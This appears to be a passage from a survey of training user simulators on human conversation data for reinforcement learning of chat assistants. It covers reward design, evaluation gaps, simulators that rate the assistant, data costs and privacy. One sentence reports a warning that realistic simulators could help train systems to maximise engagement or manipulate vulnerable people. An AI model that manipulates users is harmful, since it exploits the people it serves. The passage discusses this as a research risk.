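$T$ and $T^*$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strict the comparison is. The factor $\eta$ (not the variance bound above) lowers the reward if the score rarely changes. $D$ is the difference between the two series of scores after dynamic time warping, which stretches them to match as closely as possible. If the real customer's scores are 1, 2, 2, 4 and the simulated customer's are 1, 2, 4, $D$ is zero, and the reward falls only because the simulated conversation is one turn shorter. Training also gives less credit to turns after which the scores stay far apart.

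The version with 7 billion parameters beat every other simulator in the comparison by at least 11.4 F1 points at predicting which customers would leave their details. People who tried to tell its conversations from real ones did little better than chance.

However, those people judged the simulator, not an assistant trained with it. Chen and colleagues used the same assistant in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the simulated customers would stay realistic as an assistant changed. There are two reasons to doubt that they would. Claude had read the whole conversation before it scored each turn, so a high score at turn two may reflect a decision the customer made at turn eight. Tennenholtz and colleagues warn about this kind of leak. The reward also treats the recorded ending as correct, although a better assistant should have changed some of those endings.

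### Simulators that coach or rate the assistant

A simulator trained on human data can give the assistant feedback as well as write the user's messages, as it does in MIMESIS, by Phan and colleagues. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulator rate each of the assistant's turns, so a useful question and a pointless one can receive different amounts of credit.

The disadvantage is that one error can now distort both the conversation and the rating. If the simulator wrongly treats a table as booked, it writes a satisfied message and gives the assistant's turn a good rating. Coaching from the same simulator could reinforce the mistake further. A separate check, such as a database comparison or the reference documents in calibrated interactive RL, would not depend on the simulator's judgment.

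A more realistic simulator doesn't solve this problem, because real people can't see that a booking has failed either. Zhu and colleagues warn that realistic simulators could help someone train a system to maximise engagement or manipulate vulnerable people.

Both of these projects and the work on calibrated interactive RL report better assistants than role-players produce, but none of the three comparisons relied on people's judgments of the trained assistants. Suh and colleagues' study is still the best evidence of how people judge such assistants.

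### The price of human data

Human conversations cost much more than the computing time needed to train a simulator. In the experiments on calibrated interactive RL, fine-tuning the simulator took less than an hour on eight GPUs, while training the assistant took four to eight hours on 32. Dou and colleagues paid 11 dollars per conversation. At that price, TRACER's 8,040 training sessions would cost about 88,000 dollars, and DIAL's 160,000 would cost about 1.8 million. Companies with popular chatbots already record such conversations, but most researchers depend on public collections such as WildChat.

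More data doesn't always make a simulator more realistic. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the share of distinct words in a session was 0.48 for real users. It was 0.43 for a simulator fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions, but fell to 0.38 with 160,000 as the simulator used the most common phrases more often. One round of DIAL raised it to 0.47.

The conversations most useful for training a simulator can also be the most private. Ash's users agreed to let their sessions be used, and Slingshot AI ran scripts to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers. The researchers still can't share the data, so nobody outside can repeat the study with it. Sharing the simulator would also carry some risk, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a person's account of a divorce or an illness may identify them even without a name.

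Human data also goes out of date. Suh and colleagues created goals from WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but people may ask a 2026 assistant for different things and be less patient with its mistakes. It helps to record people using several assistants and to give the simulator a description of the current one. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest basing that description on the assistant's observed behaviour if its instructions are secret.

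A more direct remedy is to record people talking with the assistant as it changes and retrain the simulator on those conversations. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* cites a 2011 result that, in imitation learning generally, expert guidance in the situations the learner encounters can reduce error growth from quadratic to linear. With simulated users, the experts would be ordinary people talking to half-trained assistants, which brings back the expense and risk that simulation was supposed to avoid. A developer could instead collect fewer conversations and use them only to check the simulator. Three hundred would cost about 3,300 dollars at Dou and colleagues' rate, and could reveal a large change in how often people push back, give up or leave out information the assistant needs.
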